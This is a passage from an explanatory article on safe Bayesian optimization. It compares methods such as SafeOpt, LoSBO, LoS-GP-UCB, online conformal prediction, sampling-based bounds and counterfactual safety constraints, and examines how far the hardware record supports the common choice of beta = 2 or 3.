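On a real machine, the engineer has to set B, an upper limit on the function's norm in the kernel's function space, without knowing the function. Roughly, the norm is large if the function changes a lot over distances that are short compared with the length scale. With a length scale of 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2 has a norm of at least 1.5. If it falls that far over a distance of 0.5, the norm is at least 4.1. Doubling the length scale raises the second minimum to 8.1, although the function has not changed.

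Engineers may know roughly how fast a temperature can rise, but they don't think in terms of such norms. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let engineers derive an upper limit from realistic knowledge about a machine. Measurements can't provide an upper limit either. A reading of 1 shows that the norm is at least about 1, but the norm could be larger if the function dips sharply between two tested settings.

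Guessing the limit on the norm is risky whether the guess is too low or too high. With a limit of 2.5 instead of 10, up to 13 percent of runs on a single function were unsafe, although the guaranteed maximum was 1 percent. With a limit of 20, two thirds of the searches never started. Even with the correct norm, runs can still be unsafe if the length scale is wrong. In a separate test with a length scale four times too long, 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function had violations.

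Researchers are still working on this. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) covers estimating the norm from samples. In safe exploration, though, the samples would have to come from settings already known to be safe, and the function may behave differently elsewhere. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes a known limit.

### Relying on a maximum slope instead

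LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, certifies settings with the Lipschitz rule from the first worked example. After a reading y at setting x, with a measurement error of at most E, another setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The Gaussian process still guides the choice of the next test, but it no longer determines which settings count as safe. A wrong length scale or a small β can make the search slower but not unsafe. If L and E are correct, every test is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

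LoSBO also found the best settings in the comparison, because it could use β = 2 to explore boldly without endangering safety. But the researchers set L by calculating each function's steepest slope from the function itself and adding 10 percent. An engineer can't do that, and estimating the slope from data requires tests that must themselves be safe. If L is too small, even the first step can be unsafe, as the first worked example showed.

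L, the maximum slope, has the advantage that engineers can discuss it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) notes that control engineers commonly assume a known maximum slope and bounded noise. Stenger and colleagues find the slope harder to determine in practice and suggest estimating it from a simulation or a sensitivity analysis.

The limit on measurement error can also be wrong, because normally distributed noise has no maximum. If an engineer sets E at three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 will be too high by more than E. Over 100 tests, the probability of at least one such reading is 13 percent, though not every such reading would lead to an unsafe test. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives bounds for many kinds of noise, but these again depend on the function's norm.

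In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true maximum error. If E equaled the exact maximum, a safe setting close to the threshold could still produce a reading below it, and an operator might stop the machine unnecessarily.

There is no proof that LoSBO will eventually find the best reachable setting. The researchers suspect that it can fail to explore properly in unusual cases, although they never saw this happen.

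### Searching without a grid

SafeOpt needs a grid because it has to check whether a test at each safe setting could certify any setting outside the safe set. LoSBO has the same limitation.

Fiedler and colleagues' third algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, uses the slope rule without looking for expanders. When a test gives a reading y, the rule counts every setting within a distance (y − E − h)/L of the tested one as safe. The algorithm searches each of these balls for the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, which ordinary optimization software can do without a grid. On functions of one setting, it did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. On standard test functions with two, six and ten inputs, the team compared it only with random search.

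This solves the computing problem, but safe exploration with many parameters remains slow. Suppose each parameter ranges from 0 to 1, and one test can certify as safe all combinations within a distance of 0.45. With two parameters, that region covers up to 64 percent of the possible combinations. With ten, it covers less than 0.1 percent, so a single test reveals very little about which combinations are safe.

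### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

Online conformal prediction, which adjusted its caution after each result in the previous section's simple example, needs neither a norm nor a maximum slope. The method in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* keeps a running score s, which rises after each violation and falls after each safe test. It then sets

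β = Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and scores below 0 count as 0. When s reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the algorithm uses only the seed set until enough safe tests have lowered the score. Since the seed settings are safe, the number of violations can't keep growing.

Suppose an experimenter plans 100 tests and accepts at most ten violations. If the score starts at 0 and the update rate is 0.5, each violation adds 0.46 and each safe test subtracts 0.035. At first β is 0, so a setting counts as safe if the prediction itself meets the threshold. One violation raises β to 0.6 and a second in a row raises it to 1.8. After a third, the algorithm tests only seed settings for the next 12 tests. To be more cautious from the beginning, the experimenter can choose a higher starting score.

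The limit of ten violations holds for any safety function, even one with sudden jumps, as long as the seed set is safe and the experimenter notices every violation. If the safety readings are noisy, the limit holds only with a chosen probability.

But the guarantee does not restrict when violations happen. In this example, 60 safe tests in a row would lower the score to −2.1. The algorithm could then run seven unsafe tests in a row before returning to the seed set. A long safe period therefore does not mean that the next test is safer. Seven overheatings in a row might destroy a machine that could recover from one.

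### Drawing possible functions at random

Tokmak and colleagues, whose pendulum experiment appeared in the first section, replaced the norm with a model of what the function might look like. The engineer chooses a set of basic curves and a probability distribution for how strongly each contributes. A computer generates many random functions that match the readings to within the noise. At each setting, the highest and lowest values of these functions become the confidence bounds.

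More random functions make the bounds more reliable but also wider. In one example with 1,000 settings, the researchers wanted the true function to lie between the bounds with 90 percent probability. The standard calculation required 21,338 random functions, of which only 41 affected the bounds. A newer method draws a sample first and then counts the functions that affect the bounds. Its final sample needed 674 random functions and gave narrower bounds over most of the range.

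The basic curves can include jumps, which ordinary Gaussian processes represent poorly. However, the guarantee assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the randomly generated ones. If the real machine has a sudden drop in safety that the engineer's model never generates, the bounds may miss it, no matter how many functions the computer draws. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

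Even with a correct model, the guarantee applies to a function drawn at random from the model, not to every function the model could produce. With β = 2, violations occurred in 4 percent of runs on average, but in 29 percent of runs on the worst function.

### Safety limits that nobody can observe

All these methods assume that the experimenter can measure safety after a test. In medicine, a new treatment may count as safe if the patient does not do much worse than under standard care. But nobody can observe how a patient who received the new treatment would have done under standard care, so nobody can observe whether the test met the safety constraint.

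Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, estimate the missing result from earlier patients. They use some of the earlier records to train a model that predicts the result of standard care, and the rest to measure how far its predictions fall short. This gives an upper bound U on the result of standard care. A new treatment with result Y meets the constraint if

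Y − U + ω ≥ 0

where ω is how much worse the new result may be.

Suppose the model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and that 99 percent of earlier patients did at most 8 points better than predicted. U is then 18. If ω is 2, the new drug has to lower it by at least 16 points, 6 more than the prediction for standard care. Much of this caution comes from ordinary differences between patients, which more data would not remove. The researchers need at least 99 earlier patients in the second group to calculate a 99 percent bound.

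The method combines this estimate with online conformal prediction. If the permitted violation rate is α and U is too low with probability ε, the algorithm has to aim for a stricter rate:

α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε)

For α = 5 percent and ε = 1 percent, α′ is about 4 percent. With four such estimates in one constraint, α′ falls to about 1 percent.

The guarantee requires the new patients to resemble the earlier ones. If the new patients are older, for example, researchers can give the older patients in the records more weight, but they have to choose the weights correctly. They can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded.

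Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings, where the task was to recommend less popular films without lowering viewers' ratings too much. The method kept violations below the permitted rate, while ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded it. When the researchers allowed only a small ω, the method often fell back on the standard option. They warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

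### The case for cautious rules of thumb

The strongest argument for β = 2 or 3 is that these settings have worked on real hardware. Safe searches on drones, robot arms and a pendulum caused few or no violations, and patients have undergone hundreds of stimulation trials chosen by related algorithms. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge this success but conclude that the algorithms, though cautious in practice, do not guarantee that hard safety limits are respected.

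One reason for this success is that many researchers choose short length scales and keep them fixed, as Stenger and colleagues report. A short length scale builds in the assumption that safety can change quickly. In the example with one reading, β = 2 with a length scale of 0.35 certifies the same range as β = 5.2 with a length scale of 1, so a short length scale can make up for a small β. But researchers must know in advance how short to make it, and Stenger and colleagues see no clear way to determine this for a truly unknown function.

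Many teams also adjust their settings in simulations or preliminary experiments. This is sensible, but the theorem is meant for experiments that must be safe from the first test. If a team finds a good β by trial and error on the real machine, any violations during tuning belong in the safety record too.

A test record without safety violations is good evidence about the machine tested, within the range and conditions of the tests, but much weaker evidence about other machines. In Fiedler and colleagues' simulations with β = 2, 3.95 percent of runs had a violation. At that rate, if ten laboratories each ran one search on a different function of this kind, there would be a 67 percent chance that none of them saw a violation. Ruling out a rate this high with 95 percent confidence would take 75 runs on different machines, all without a violation.

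The published record on controller tuning is too small to show whether the safety guarantees hold in practice. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, at most 53 could have used safe Bayesian optimization, since the other 57 used the basic method. Even if all 53 had used it, each in a single run on a different machine with no safety violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 5.5 percent. In fact, at least one study did report violations. Researchers may also be less likely to publish an experiment that broke a robot.

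Counting only violations also ignores much of the evidence, because every reading tests the model, even one far from the safety limit. Before each test, a team can record the model's predicted range for the reading, including noise. If the range extends two standard deviations either side of the prediction, about five readings in 100 should fall outside it. If 20 do, the model is overconfident, even if no test has been unsafe, and the team can widen the bounds before moving closer to the limit. This check cannot detect a sudden drop in safety just beyond the tested settings, so the team still needs small steps or an independent way to stop the test.
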